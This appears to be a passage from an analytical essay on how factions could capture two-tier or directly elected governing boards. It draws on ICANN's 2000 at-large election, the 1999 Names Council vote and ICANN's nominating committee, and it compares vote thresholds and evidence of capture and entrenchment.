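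A two-tier election fits this description if the councillors always follow their voters, so the limit applies to both methods. The coalition's share of the electorate shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, though extremely slowly. The practical threat is smaller than this suggests, because the other participants must vote at random, the coalition must see their votes first, and the result it can force may not be the one it wants.

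### When some groups stay at home

The best theoretical argument for two tiers concerns members who don't vote. Böttcher and Kernell give an example with three groups of five eligible members. All five vote in one group, but only three vote in each of the other two, which makes 11 voters in total. The voters in the two low-turnout groups are likely to choose correctly, while those in the full-turnout group are just as likely to choose wrongly.

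If these chances are 90 per cent, the correct outcome wins 94.5 per cent of the time with a council but only 68.5 per cent of the time in a direct vote. The quiet groups cast six votes to the busy group's five, so one or two mistakes can change a direct result. With a council, the quiet groups elect two of the three councillors, which matches their two-thirds share of eligible members. The busy group could be a region where a company has persuaded all its employees to vote.

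But Böttcher and Kernell found that even with uneven turnout, direct voting remains better if voters in every group are equally likely to be right. A council gains the advantage only when the groups with low turnout are also substantially more likely to choose correctly. They conclude that under these conditions layered voting often represents the whole eligible membership better, and that a larger council should do so better than a small one.

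The argument also depends on the voters in a low-turnout group resembling those who stay at home. A faction can make these voters unrepresentative, and win the council, by supplying two of the three voters in each low-turnout group. Anyone relying on the argument therefore needs to know why turnout is low and who still votes. Böttcher and Kernell illustrate their claim with this one small example and suggest that others test the theory against real elections.

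### Where real boards depart from the models

Most of these models allow only two options. With three, a small party can gain from a split between its larger rivals. Galam (2008), in *Sociophysics*, describes two large parties that will not cooperate with each other but will both accept a third. Whenever a group of three contains one supporter of each party, the smallest party wins the seat as a compromise. If the large parties have 45 per cent support each and the small one has 10 per cent, the small party wins 15 per cent of the groups and has a 22 per cent chance of taking the top position after a second tier. In a direct vote won by the most popular candidate, it would have almost no chance once the electorate was reasonably large.

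With enough layers, the small party becomes certain to win as long as neither rival has a majority. In *The drastic outcomes from voting alliances in three-party bottom-up democratic voting*, Galam (2013) worked through the other possible alliances and found that the result depends heavily on who will support whom. In a board election with several candidates, a faction's size may therefore matter less than whether its rivals prefer it to each other.

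Groups with an even number of members can tie. If groups of four resolve every tie in favour of the party already in power, a challenger needs about 77 per cent support to win after many layers, so the incumbents can survive with about 23 per cent. Galam suggests this explains why some leaders seem secure until they suddenly fall. The effect is smaller in a two-tier body. With two layers of four-member groups, a challenger has an even chance of winning at about 68 per cent support, and larger groups bring that figure closer to half. Once a faction had taken control, the tie rule would still help protect it from members who wanted to remove it.

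The models also assume that councillors faithfully pass on their voters' choice. A real councillor can change sides or accept a favour, so a faction may be able to wait until the council is elected and then approach the few members it needs. Theorists have studied a similar problem, in which a faction can choose whom to corrupt as the voting proceeds. Simple majority still withstands about √*n* corrupt participants out of *n*. Goldwasser, Kalai and Park report in *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited* that Lichtenstein, Linial and Saks proved no rule can do better if each participant sends a single yes or no. The extra protection from repeated majorities of three therefore disappears when a faction can pick its targets during the voting.

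The least realistic assumption is that groups are random, because people who share a region or a profession tend to have similar employers, information and opinions. Assigning members to groups by lot would make the groups closer to random, but councillors would no longer represent a recognisable community. With ordinary districts, a company's employees are concentrated where it has offices, so it could hold a strong position in several districts before recruiting anyone.

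## Capturing an open electorate

If anyone can join an organisation, a faction that lacks supporters among the existing members can recruit new members. ICANN's election of October 2000, the direct vote that replaced the council plan after Cairo, was a large-scale test of this. Any internet user aged 16 or over with an email and a postal address could join for free. In Japan, companies urged their employees to join and told them how to vote, and the candidate they backed won the Asia-Pacific seat by a landslide. Nobody has shown that the companies' instructions decided the result.

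### How a faction goes about it

A faction has to enrol its supporters before the membership list closes. If it waits until the last few days, its opponents have no time to respond. ICANN closed its list on 31 July 2000, two months before voting began and more than five weeks before it finalised the ballot, so anyone who disliked a candidate in September could no longer join to vote against him.

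The faction also has to decide where to recruit. If each region or branch fills its own seat, each recruit helps most where few other people vote.

Proxies can reduce the number of recruits a faction needs. A proxy, sometimes in the form of a power of attorney, lets one person cast another's vote, so the faction can use the votes of members who would not have voted. Suppose an organisation has 100,000 members and 5,000 of them vote, all against the faction. The faction can still win a majority with 5,001 proxies from the other 95,000, or about one absent member in 19. Each ICANN member voted online with a PIN, but a member who handed over their login details gave an organiser much the same power as a proxy.

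Finally, the faction should agree on one candidate for each seat so that its supporters don't split their votes. This matters less if voters can rank the candidates.

Honest campaigns, too, sign up supporters and unite behind one candidate, so a membership drive is not enough to show capture. It also matters whether the recruits chose freely and whether the group's influence was out of proportion to its legitimate stake.

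### The rules ICANN chose

A committee of seven, two of them ICANN directors, drafted the election rules. One of the outside members was Chuck Costello of the Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections around the world. He also wrote the Carter Center's report on the election, so he was judging a design he had helped create.

Costello's committee considered a single worldwide ballot but recommended a separate contest in each region. ICANN's bylaws required directors from all five regions, and the supporting organisations had filled their nine seats without regard to geography. Some people argued that separate contests would also stop a company or a pressure group from sweeping the election. The committee did not find this argument compelling and thought other measures against capture were more appropriate.

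Members in each region ranked the candidates under the single transferable vote. Each region had one seat to fill, so the winner needed a majority, after transfers if necessary.

Candidates reached the ballot either through a nominating committee appointed by the board or by collecting endorsements from members. ICANN first proposed that member-nominated candidates need support from 10 per cent of their region's members. After protests, it lowered this to 2 per cent, with a minimum of 20 people. No ballot could have more than seven names.

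To limit the influence of money, ICANN gave every candidate a standard web page and a forum for answering questions, but it could not restrict what anyone spent elsewhere. It also refused to give candidates the members' email addresses, to protect members' privacy. This disadvantaged independent candidates, because a company or association that backed someone already had a list of its own people.

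### From applications to votes

ICANN expected at most about 20,000 people to register. Its president said the servers could handle roughly 100 applications a day, with peaks of 500. *The Public Voice, Legitimacy, and ICANN* (2001), an interim report by the NGO and Academic ICANN Study, says they received 24,310 on the busiest day. ICANN had increased the servers' capacity by then, but the servers had failed repeatedly in the final weeks and some people had given up. Nobody knows how many people the failures kept out. Activist groups asked for a later deadline, but ICANN's managers refused.

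The Carter Center counted about 158,000 people who completed the first stage. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study reported 176,837 registrations, including duplicates and invalid entries. ICANN later put the number of valid records at 143,806.

ICANN then mailed a PIN to each applicant's physical address. Applicants had to enter it on the website by 8 September to become full members. Only 76,183 did so, and fewer than half of them voted.

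This check was meant to stop one person from registering many times, but it also kept out honest applicants. ICANN wrote all the addresses in the Latin alphabet, which may have prevented some postal services from delivering the letters. Undelivered letters were still coming back the following year, especially from China. In Africa, 787 people applied, 315 activated their membership and 130 voted.

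The check was also fairly easy to evade. Costello thought that someone with several email addresses could easily register more than once, and that an organised group might do this enough times to change a result. ICANN could not reject repeated postal addresses, because family members might share a home. ICANN knew about these weaknesses beforehand and accepted them, mainly because better checks would have cost more.

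Voting ran from 1 to 10 October through an American contractor, election.com. The system failed on the first day and again in the last hour, so ICANN kept the polls open for an extra half hour. On the final day, 2,800 people got an error message when they tried to vote, but 2,685 of them returned and voted. These failures did less damage than those during registration, because ICANN knew who the affected voters were and could write to them.

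### The results

| Region | Members | Votes cast | Turnout | Winner | Winner's share of first preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 321 | 130 | 40.5% | Nii Quaynor | 52% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3,571 | 1,402 | 39.3% | Ivan Moura Campos | 67% |
| North America | 10,694 | 3,449 | 32.3% | Karl Auerbach | Under 50%; won after transfers |
| Europe | 23,519 | 11,309 | 48.1% | Andy Müller-Maguhn | 52% |
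| Asia-Pacific | 38,397 | 17,745 | 46.2% | Masanobu Katoh | 78% |
| Total | 76,502 | 34,035 | 44.5% | | |

Each region elected one director, so a vote in Africa had about 136 times the weight of a vote in Asia-Pacific. Costello's committee had expected later worldwide elections for the other four at-large seats to offset this imbalance.

Auerbach and Müller-Maguhn had both reached the ballot through members' endorsements. Auerbach, an engineer at Cisco, was among the board's harshest critics and had called for ICANN's president and general counsel to resign. Müller-Maguhn was the spokesman of the Chaos Computer Club, a group of German hackers and civil libertarians. Supporters of the council had wanted it partly to keep out candidates they considered "fringe", and a council majority might well have rejected both men.

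### Japan, China and the race for members

The largest membership drive began in Japan in May 2000. A Japanese professor, Jun Murai, had sat on ICANN's board since its creation, and many people in Japan's internet industry feared that the country would lose its only seat. ICANN's first membership figures, released that month, showed almost as many members in South Korea as in Japan. Companies and industry associations set up the Japan ICANN Forum, which published instructions in Japanese on how to register and vote. Many member companies emailed their employees to encourage them to register, and later told them how to vote and for whom.

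Japan had 338 verified members on 22 May, 20,261 by 19 July and 38,931 by the end of July. According to the NGO and Academic ICANN Study, a banner on the front page of Yahoo! Japan brought in more people than the forum's own efforts. The campaign claimed that without enough members Japan would have no director and its national interest would suffer. Many recruits may therefore have been responding to a public, if nationalistic, appeal rather than an employer's order.

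Other countries responded, and verified membership in China rose from 71 on 19 July to 28,732 a week later. The country's network information centre is believed to have organised the membership drive there, which offered new members the chance to win a computer. In the same week, membership rose from 71 to 10,780 in Taiwan and from 1,146 to 6,247 in South Korea. This rush caused most of the server failures that kept people elsewhere from registering.

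These enrolments produced far fewer votes than members. The two candidates from China received 2,499 votes between them, although 33,670 people had registered there by the end of July. Even if all those votes came from China, only about one Chinese applicant in 13 both completed the process and supported a Chinese candidate. The postal service may have been too slow, or, as the interim report suggested, organisations may have registered people in groups at the same address and ICANN may have rejected many of the entries. If the report was right, the PIN letters did hinder organised enrolment, although they can't have been a good way to tell it apart from ordinary postal failure.

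Katoh received 13,913 votes. The forum had worried that several Japanese candidates would split the vote, but ICANN's nominating committee chose only one.

The membership drive also made it harder for other candidates to reach the ballot. Candidates needed endorsements from 2 per cent of the region's members, so new Japanese members raised the number that a candidate from a smaller country had to find. Kuo-Wei Wu of Taiwan collected 765 endorsements and missed the ballot by three. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study could not explain why ICANN had required 768 when its own count of members gave a threshold of 765. Two per cent of the 38,397 members in the Carter Center's figures is 767.94, which rounds up to 768, so ICANN may have used a slightly later count. Yukika Matsumoto, whom Japanese, Korean and Australian civil society groups had put forward as an alternative to Katoh, also missed the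 threshold.

JCA-NET, a network of Japanese activists, objected at the time that large companies and the telecommunications ministry were mobilising voters from above. The At-Large Study Committee's *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001) quotes the Japanese writer Toshimaru Ogura, who described an internal document under which the electronics company Hitachi had to produce 1,500 registrations, with managers asking each office and section for three and requiring a report to show that they had met the quota. Costello also mentioned information from a Japanese campaign group that a corporation and some government agencies had solicited registrations and votes for a Japanese candidate. The two accounts may rest on the same evidence, and neither the committee nor Costello investigated it.

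Some Japanese observers saw less wrong with this than foreigners did. Until the mid-1980s, Japanese employers and trade unions regularly told their employees and members how to vote in public elections, and people generally did not think this unfair unless it broke a specific law. ICANN had few campaign rules and no way to enforce them, so the companies that instructed their staff could fairly say that nobody had forbidden it.

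### National majorities elsewhere

Germany dominated the European election in a different way. The news site Spiegel Online ran a campaign about ICANN, other German media followed, and an active community of internet users organised its own events. Germany ended up with more registrations than the rest of Europe combined, and three of the seven candidates were German. Müller-Maguhn won with almost 6,000 votes.

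Neither the Carter Center nor the NGO and Academic ICANN Study reported that anyone had instructed German voters how to vote. The campaigners persuaded people in public, where opponents could reply. Other countries' media were free to do the same, but a Norwegian candidate got almost no coverage even in Scandinavia. Germany had more influence than its share of European internet users would suggest, but this looks more like the result of indifference elsewhere than of an attempt at capture.

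Brazil had 80 per cent of the registrations in Latin America and the Caribbean, after a late campaign to sign up members. In North America, many people feared that big companies would use their employees to win the seat. Researchers found no evidence that any company had tried, and Auerbach's victory is hard to reconcile with a corporate takeover. No one alleged capture in Africa, where it would have been easiest.

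### Whether anyone captured a seat

Asia-Pacific is the only region where there is evidence that organisations directed people's votes. Katoh beat the runner-up by 12,163 votes, so Hitachi's 1,500 registrations could not have decided the election even if they had all become votes for him. About eight companies with similar quotas could have decided it if all their recruits had voted for him. But some employees would have supported him anyway, and many people outside these companies clearly did. The evidence supports the claim that there was an attempt to control one seat by directing votes, but does not establish that the attempt was necessary or that Katoh lacked genuine support.

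Nobody could settle the question. The Carter Center concluded that registration problems made it "virtually impossible" to assess the integrity of the voters' list, the security of the PINs or the secrecy of the vote. ICANN had planned a monitoring committee, but it never operated. Costello and a colleague read the official candidate forum online and travelled to New York to watch the count. They learned of the Asian campaigns only second-hand, mostly afterwards. Costello reported that people in Asia had apparently been registered in batches, and warned that whoever enrolled them might also have cast their votes.

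The NGO and Academic ICANN Study also could not estimate the amount of fraud or determine whether interest groups had captured any of the directors. Turnout figures were available only as totals, with no breakdown of the votes by nationality.

Costello still judged the election acceptable as an experiment, and the losing candidates made no serious complaint. He acknowledged that it had depended largely on good faith, and reported the argument that too little was at stake for anyone to bother stealing the election. That argument would not apply to a board that could delay a valuable AI product.

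A council would probably have kept the Japanese campaign from being sure of a seat. Suppose each region had elected the same number of councillors, who then chose the directors by majority vote. The campaign could have won every Asia-Pacific seat on the council and still held only a fifth of the total. But ICANN's rules required a director from each region, so councillors from the other four could have chosen Asia-Pacific's director against the wishes of most voters there. If Katoh's support was genuine, doing so would have overruled a fair result.

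Electing directors by region did more to contain the campaign, because it limited Katoh's voters to one seat. They cast 41 per cent of all votes worldwide. If they had voted as a bloc in a single worldwide election, they could have won two of the five seats under the single transferable vote. Under a winner-take-all rule, they might have won all five if their opponents were divided.

### How few votes would have been enough

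Regional seats protect against a faction that is strong in one place but help a faction whose supporters are spread across the regions where few people vote. In 2000, a majority required 66 votes in Africa, 702 in Latin America and 1,725 in North America. Those 2,493 votes, 7.3 per cent of the total, would have elected three of the five directors.

If each region had instead filled an equal share of a council by winner-take-all voting, the same 2,493 people would have controlled three fifths of it, enough to choose all five directors if the council elected them by majority vote. To win all five in the direct election, a faction would also have needed majorities in Europe and Asia-Pacific, for a total of 17,021 votes.

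| Method, with the turnout of 2000 | One director | Three directors | All five directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct election, one seat for each region | 66 | 2,493 | 17,021 |
| Council with equal regional seats, choosing by majority | 2,493 | 2,493 | 2,493 |
| Direct election in one worldwide electorate, proportional | 5,673 | 17,018 | 28,363 |

The table gives the smallest number of votes that would guarantee each result if the faction could place them wherever it liked. It shows why a model with equal districts, in which a faction needs about a quarter of the vote, is too optimistic for a global organisation. When one region casts 130 votes and another casts 17,745, the share needed can fall below a tenth.

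ICANN's abandoned plan of 1999 would have made its council much harder to take over through the smallest regions than the council in the table, because the whole membership would have elected some of the councillors. If each region had chosen two of the 18 councillors by winner-take-all voting and the worldwide membership had chosen the other eight proportionally, winning the three smallest regions would have produced only six councillors. The way to win a majority of ten with the fewest votes would have been to win Europe as well. That would have taken 8,148 votes in all, or 24 per cent, and produced eight regional councillors and two worldwide ones.

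These totals assume that the faction's supporters are already among those who voted. If it had to recruit new voters and everyone else opposed it, it would have needed 131 people in Africa, 1,403 in Latin America and 3,450 in North America, or 4,984 in all. About eight times as many people joined in Japan in roughly ten weeks. The hard part would have been finding recruits on three continents, because most of a national campaign's supporters are at home. A multinational technology company already has employees in many countries, although it might struggle to find 131 people in a region where it has no office.

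A faction also couldn't have known that so few Africans would vote. But ICANN published registration figures by country while people could still join, so any organiser could see which regions had few members. Rivals could have seen a late surge in one of those regions just as easily, and Japan's early lead did lead its neighbours to recruit members of their own.

### Two answers to the problem

In early 2001 ICANN appointed the At-Large Study Committee to recommend a permanent system. Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, chaired it, and Costello was one of two vice-chairmen. In November the committee concluded that voting based on email addresses was "obviously open to national capture". It had found no way to hold a purely online election among email users and be even moderately confident that the election was free of capture and fraud. Adding letters by post complicated the process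 and threatened ICANN's finances.

But the committee recommended keeping direct election. Members would elect six directors themselves, one from each of six regions. The committee also proposed regional councils, but these would organise members and develop policy. Its main defence against capture was a narrower electorate. At first, only people who held an internet domain name would be able to vote, and they would pay an annual fee. A person who held several names would still have one vote.

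The committee argued that these members would be easier to identify and would care more about ICANN's work. The low barrier to entry in 2000 seemed to have attracted many people who had no interest in ICANN or joined because of national rivalry. The committee's own consultation gives this some support. The committee wrote to more than 143,000 people who had registered for the election, but only 100 people posted in its online forum, and six wrote more than half of the messages.

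*ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice*, published by the NGO and Academic ICANN Study in August 2001, had already argued against such restrictions. The study's members included the two American groups that had campaigned for direct election before Cairo, and three losing candidates from 2000. They wanted nine directly elected directors and free membership for anyone who completed a simple registration. They accepted that national domination was a real concern but thought people exaggerated it. They argued that apparent capture might be only a vigorous effort to register voters, and that the best response was wider participation and clearer rules.

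The independent researchers had the stronger argument on domain names, pointing out that a faction could register many of them. A fee would discourage poor members more than rich organisations. At a hypothetical 20 dollars each, 4,984 recruits would cost a company about 100,000 dollars. The official committee admitted that a faction could still capture one region under its plan. It assumed that organisations would not try to influence large numbers of domain holders, and that any attempt would be exposed and backfire. Yet Katoh kept his seat even though Hitachi's alleged quota came to light.

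The NGO and Academic ICANN Study also said that direct election carried less risk of capture than indirect election, because far more people held the real power to decide. The totals from 2000 support this if a faction wants every seat, but not if it wants a single director. A council that chose by majority would have raised the number of votes needed to win one seat from 66 to 2,493. The study's argument is more convincing when a faction hopes to win over the councillors themselves, since a handful of people are easier to approach than thousands.

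They proposed filling five of the nine seats by region and four worldwide, with no region winning more than one of the worldwide seats. If a proportional vote had filled those four in 2000, a faction would have needed at least 8,148 votes to win five of the nine directors, by taking one worldwide seat and every regional seat except Asia-Pacific's. That is over three times the votes it needed to win three of the five directors in the actual election.

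The researchers also suggested auditing a random sample of members. This could catch invented voters cheaply. If one name in ten were false, a check of 30 names would find at least one false name about 96 per cent of the time. An audit would not show whether the genuine members had voted freely. The researchers estimated that the 2000 election had cost around 350,000 dollars, or about ten dollars per vote cast, and believed ICANN could afford to continue.

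ICANN adopted neither plan. In February 2002 its president called for "deep, meaningful, structural reform", and for national governments to actively back and participate in it. Later that year ICANN reorganised its board and abolished direct elections. A nominating committee began choosing the directors for most of the seats that the supporting organisations did not fill.

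## Capturing an intermediate council

When ICANN abolished direct elections, it left the choice of most directors to small groups of electors. A faction no longer had to recruit thousands of internet users, because about a dozen well-placed people could decide who joined the board. But the history of these electors, and of a British co-operative with a similar structure, shows little sign of outsiders taking control and much more evidence of entrenchment, in which the people who already run an organisation keep choosing one another.

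### Ways to control a few electors

The simplest way to control a council is to win seats that nobody else wants. According to the Berkman Center's notes, Michael Schneider, a member of ICANN's Names Council, said in 1999 that people might not want to serve on a council that only chose directors once a year. If a faction's candidate is the only one standing for a seat, the faction can win it without persuading any ordinary members.

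Some of the people Berman and colleagues consulted wanted to give ICANN's proposed council a permanent role in policy, including the power to review the board's decisions, so that members would take more interest in the council. Making its seats more attractive might also encourage the aggressive campaigning that the council's supporters hoped to avoid.

A faction that already holds some council seats can trade votes. Suppose 19 electors fill three board seats one at a time, and a candidate needs ten votes to win. A bloc of six and a bloc of five can't elect anyone alone. If they support each other's candidates, their 11 votes win two seats, and they can fill the third by agreeing on a candidate. The other eight electors then get nothing. Bargaining doesn't always amount to capture, since two groups may honestly settle on people both can accept, but members can't judge a bargain that is hidden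 from them.

An employer can also pressure an individual elector, and a company can offer one a contract or support for a later candidacy. If the council publishes each elector's vote, members can see whom their electors supported, but anyone who bought a vote can also check that it was cast as agreed. A secret ballot protects honest electors from their employers, but it also prevents members from identifying dishonest ones. A small council makes conflicts of interest easier to check, because 19 electors can declare their employers and financial interests. ICANN could never have checked the interests of the 34,035 people who voted in 2000.

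Finally, a faction can control the list of candidates. If every candidate is acceptable to the faction, the winner will be too, however freely the electors vote. This power is greatest when the same small group both screens the applicants and makes the final choice.

### Distant members and informed electors

Berman and colleagues predicted that members who only chose electors would fail to "watchdog" the board. A member who dislikes a director's decisions can vote against that director in a direct election. In a two-tier election, the member has to find out which councillors supported the director, wait until their seats come up and hope that their replacements will choose differently. Candidates for the board also have no reason to campaign among the members, so the members hear less about them.

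Defenders of a council reply that most members would never have examined the candidates. A small group can read applications, interview candidates, check references and argue about whom to choose. The Names Council, for example, had 19 electors for 14 candidates and took straw polls before it voted, according to a *New York Times* summary that Farber circulated in *ICANN Start Elections* (1999).

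This argument is good on competence but weaker on loyalty, since electors can examine candidates thoroughly and still choose one who serves the electors' own interests. Electors also know some candidates better, usually because they have worked with them. The knowledge that helps a council reject unsuitable people can therefore give insiders an advantage over better candidates from elsewhere.

### The Names Council election of 1999

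The Names Council was part of ICANN's supporting organisation for domain names. Seven constituencies held three seats each on the council: commercial users, trademark owners, internet providers, non-commercial users, registrars (which sell domain names), registries (which maintain the lists of domain names), and the managers of national domains such as .uk.

Network Solutions, the company that ran .com, .net and .org, held all three registry seats on the Names Council. *ICANN, NSI at Odds Again Over Names Council Makeup* (Ginty, 1999) reported that ICANN's board voted unanimously in August 1999 to limit the company's representation. The company kept one seat, which left 19 electors when the council first chose directors in October.

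Network Solutions held a seventh of the council, which gave it strong influence over the choice of its own overseers, so the board had good reason to step in. But ICANN was in a public dispute with the company over control of domain names, and the board had just removed two of its opponent's votes. A board that can remove votes could use that power against honest critics as easily as against a monopolist.

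ICANN (1999) amended its bylaws in September to settle other details of the vote. To win, a candidate needed the support of at least half of all 19 council members, which meant ten. The council's three directors had to come from different world regions. A councillor who accepted a nomination had to stay out of the discussion and the vote, and the councillor's constituency could name a substitute. Some councillors complained that this last rule was unnecessary and came only weeks before the election. The board agreed that it should have acted sooner but kept the rule.

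Under the council's successive run-offs, the same ten electors could have chosen all three directors, as long as they picked people from different regions. Three full constituencies, such as trademark owners, commercial users and internet providers, had nine votes between them and needed only one more elector to reach ten.

Alejandro Pisanty, a Mexican academic, won the first seat, which carried a three-year term. Amadeu Abril i Abril, a Spanish law professor, won the second, which carried a two-year term. Technical problems stalled the vote for the third seat, which carried a one-year term. The tally at that point comes from a *New York Times* report that Jefferson (1999) forwarded to colleagues in *Amusing Internet voting irony*. Two trademark lawyers led, Jonathan Cohen of Canada with six votes and Peter Dengate-Thrush of New Zealand with five. Rick White, a former American congressman,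 and Don Telage, an executive at Network Solutions, had three each. Nii Quaynor, the Ghanaian computer scientist who later won Africa's seat in the direct election, had two.

Cohen eventually won, and ICANN's Address Supporting Organization lists him among the nine new directors whom ICANN announced on 28 October.

The tally makes it unlikely that a single disciplined majority controlled the election. A bloc with ten votes could have elected its candidate at once, but the leading candidate had only six. Business interests were also divided. Trademark groups favoured Cohen, while companies such as AT&T backed White. Network Solutions failed to get its own executive elected.

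The complaint of private vote trading that Berman and colleagues relayed is harder to dismiss. Filling the seats in sequence would have made deals easier, because an elector could support someone else's candidate for the first seat in return for help with the second. The regional rule gave electors another reason to vote tactically, since each early winner ruled out other candidates from the same region. But Berman and colleagues didn't identify any deal or anyone who made one, so the complaint is plausible but unproven.

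The evidence of an insider advantage is clearer. According to the *New York Times* report, White was the only candidate who had not been deeply involved in the disputes that created ICANN. Cohen represented the trademark constituency on the Names Council until his election to the board, according to his biography in ICANN (1999). The rule on nominated councillors stopped him from voting for himself, but his colleagues could still prefer someone they knew.

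Individual owners of domain names had no constituency. In *ICANN nominates 3 non-US board members to counter bias*, Farber (1999) circulated a Silicon.com report of an informal pre-election poll of 48 of these owners. One approved of Cohen and 21 disapproved, while seven approved of Abril i Abril and 22 disapproved. They wanted Quaynor and the American engineer Karl Auerbach, who both won seats a year later when individual users voted directly.

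A poll of 48 campaigners is weak evidence of what internet users in general wanted, and Quaynor won in 2000 with the support of about half of Africa's 130 voters. Even so, the two elections suggest that the council and the individual users wanted different people. ICANN had given the votes to organised industries and professions, so their use of those votes doesn't mean that an outside faction had captured the council.

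### ICANN's nominating committee

ICANN's 2002 reforms let a nominating committee fill the largest share of board seats. The committee screens applicants and makes the final choice. For most of its history it has had 15 voting members. Five are appointed by the At-Large Advisory Committee, a 15-person group that represents individual internet users within ICANN. Constituencies concerned with generic domains such as .com appoint seven. The managers of national domains, the regional address registries and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards, appoint one each. ICANN's board appoints the nominating committee's chair, who has no vote.

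Under a simple majority rule, eight of the 15 committee members could choose every director whose seat is open. The seven members from the generic domain constituencies would need only one more vote, but they include registries, trademark owners and non-commercial users, who often disagree. Members also serve short terms, so a faction would have to keep placing its people on the committee to keep a majority.

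The committee now fills eight of the board's 16 voting seats, according to BTW Media's *Sixteen voting directors and the scale of global claims*. Other ICANN bodies fill seven, and the president holds the last. Directors must act in ICANN's interests as they see them, not as representatives of the people who selected them.

From the beginning, the committee chose some people who were already prominent in ICANN. APTLD, an association of Asia-Pacific domain registries, listed the committee's first eight directors in 2003. They included Vinton Cerf, who had joined the board in 1999 through a supporting organisation, and Ivan Moura Campos, who had won the Latin American seat in the direct election. The committee also gave Abril i Abril a place on the council that succeeded the Names Council.

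Michael Palage, an American lawyer who once served on both the board and the nominating committee, argues that the habit has become a threat to ICANN's independence. In a September 2025 letter to the board's chair, which accompanied his CircleID article *Failure in ICANN’s Governance Framework* (2025), he counted only three of the committee's eight appointees to the board as "unaffiliated", meaning that they had limited or no prior experience of ICANN. They were Chris Chapman, Catherine Adeya and Sajid Rahman. The number was about to fall to two, because the committee had declined to reappoint Chapman, an Australian former regulator who had become the board's vice chair within three years. In the article, Palage wrote that "affiliated" directors had captured the board, and that ICANN risked becoming a trade association in all but name.

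The committee's new choices support his point about familiarity. It picked Constance Bommelaer de Leusse and Raúl Echeberría, both former senior vice presidents of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes the open internet. Murphy (2025), in *AI experts replace Chapman on ICANN board*, noted that Echeberría had been involved with ICANN since its early days. ICANN's *1999 GNSO Council Structure* lists him as a non-commercial member of the Names Council that year. Palage himself described both newcomers as accomplished and qualified.

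Two independent reviews had called for more unaffiliated directors. The 2007 review described strong, unaffiliated directors as central to the committee's purpose and called for controls to stop the committee from becoming "an alternative path to a leadership position" for people whose own constituencies had turned them down. The 2018 review recommended that at least three of the eight directors be unaffiliated.

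The ICANN working group that considered the first review accepted the principle, but thought independence from every interest in the ICANN community would be very hard, perhaps impossible, to achieve. It also noted that the law did not require such independence. After the second review, the board accepted most of the recommendations in September 2023 but postponed this one. It sent the question to one board committee, which passed it to another in June 2024.

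By the 2018 standard, the board met the recommended minimum before the 2025 selections and fell one director short afterwards. This is a much smaller change than the word "captured" implies. The passages Palage quotes from the two reviews recommend a safeguard, but they contain no finding that a faction had taken control. His count also shows that the unaffiliated category is hard to define. Chapman had served three years on the board and Rahman was about to start another term, so both already had plenty of experience of ICANN. A rule would have to specify whether a director counts as unaffiliated only when first selected or throughout several terms.

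A deeper weakness in Palage's claim is that familiarity with ICANN doesn't by itself make people a faction. A registry executive, a trademark lawyer and a free speech campaigner may all have spent 20 years at ICANN meetings but want different things from ICANN. To show capture, Palage would need evidence that affiliated directors vote together for an interest that has more power than its stake justifies. Evidence of who pays these directors, and how they vote on decisions that affect their employers, would be far more useful than a count of newcomers.

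ICANN had still not settled the question in March 2026, more than 18 years after the first review. ICANN's *Meeting of the Governance Committee of the Board (BGC)* (2026) records the case against a fixed quota, though it does not mention Palage. The committee noted that the board had always included people from outside ICANN's circle, as well as people who met the US tax authority's definition of an independent director. That definition deals mainly with pay and business dealings, so someone can meet it after decades of involvement in ICANN. The proposed definition of "unaffiliated" went further, and commenters had found it complicated and hard to apply. Committee members also pointed out that newcomers need time to learn ICANN's work and that strict criteria could exclude good candidates.

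These objections are reasonable, but the sitting directors decide whether to adopt a rule that would limit the selection of people like themselves. They also have a practical reason to want more independence. The governance committee recalled that the board had once needed a separate committee of directors without conflicts of interest to handle its programme for new domain endings, and wanted enough independent directors to avoid doing that again. The two dangers can combine, because insiders on a regulator's board may have employers that depend on its decisions. An outside company could then gain influence through insiders it already employs.

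The dispute over Chapman, the board's vice chair, shows that the board doesn't control the nominating committee. The board appoints the committee's chair and sends the committee advice on the skills it wants, such as the letter that ICANN (2025) published in October. But the committee had removed the board's vice chair two years in a row. Murphy (2025) reported in *Sinha angry with Chapman’s firing as ICANN vice chair* that Tripti Sinha, who chaired the board, accused the committee at a meeting in Dublin that month of disregarding the board's guidance on experience and continuity. Tom Barrett, the committee's new chair, replied that no applicant "gets a golden ticket", including board leaders.

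ICANN's board lost two vice chairs, which would not have happened if it could keep its favourites in office. The directors also promoted newcomers, making Chapman vice chair and then giving the post to Rahman, as ICANN's *Tripti Sinha Reappointed Board Chair and Sajid Rahman Appointed Vice Chair* (2025) records. The evidence fits entrenchment of a wider community of ICANN regulars better than a board that chooses its own successors.

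Nothing more can be established about Chapman's removal because the committee's deliberations are secret. Palage believes that a "whisper campaign" of private criticism cost Chapman his seat, and says he saw a similar campaign against another candidate when he served on the committee. Chapman called the circumstances "very odd". Barrett refused to discuss how the committee had decided, and said it was inappropriate for directors to question its choice without knowing the reasons. Confidentiality lets committee members speak frankly about applicants, who might not apply without it. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the committee judged a candidate fairly or was swayed by a smear.

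Palage's account also bears on the claim that small groups examine candidates more closely. He says the committee first chose someone else in 2022, overlooking inconsistencies in that person's academic qualifications, and turned to Chapman, its reserve choice, after discovering the error. If Palage is right, the committee eventually caught a problem that a mass electorate might have missed, but it didn't look properly until after it had made its choice.

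### The At-Large director

Individual internet users elected five ICANN directors in 2000, but now their representatives choose only one. The electorate has shrunk from tens of thousands to 20. According to NicNames, the voters are the 15 members of the At-Large Advisory Committee and the chairs of five regional user organisations. If all 20 vote, a simple majority is 11, a sixth of the 66 votes that would have won the least contested seat, Africa's, in 2000.

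Each regional organisation brings together local internet groups, such as consumer associations and chapters of the Internet Society, and some individual members. It supplies three electors: its chair and two members of the advisory committee. The nominating committee appoints the other five electors.

A faction that relied on the regions alone would need to control four of the five, which would give it 12 votes. If it also had all five electors from the nominating committee, it would need only two regions. The advisory committee appoints a third of the nominating committee's voting members, and the nominating committee in turn appoints a third of the advisory committee.

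A company might find it easier to set up or join local user groups than to recruit thousands of voters. But it would have to do so in several regions and then influence the people those groups chose, most of whom know one another. There is no evidence that any company or government has tried. Success would also bring little power, since this director has one vote in 16.

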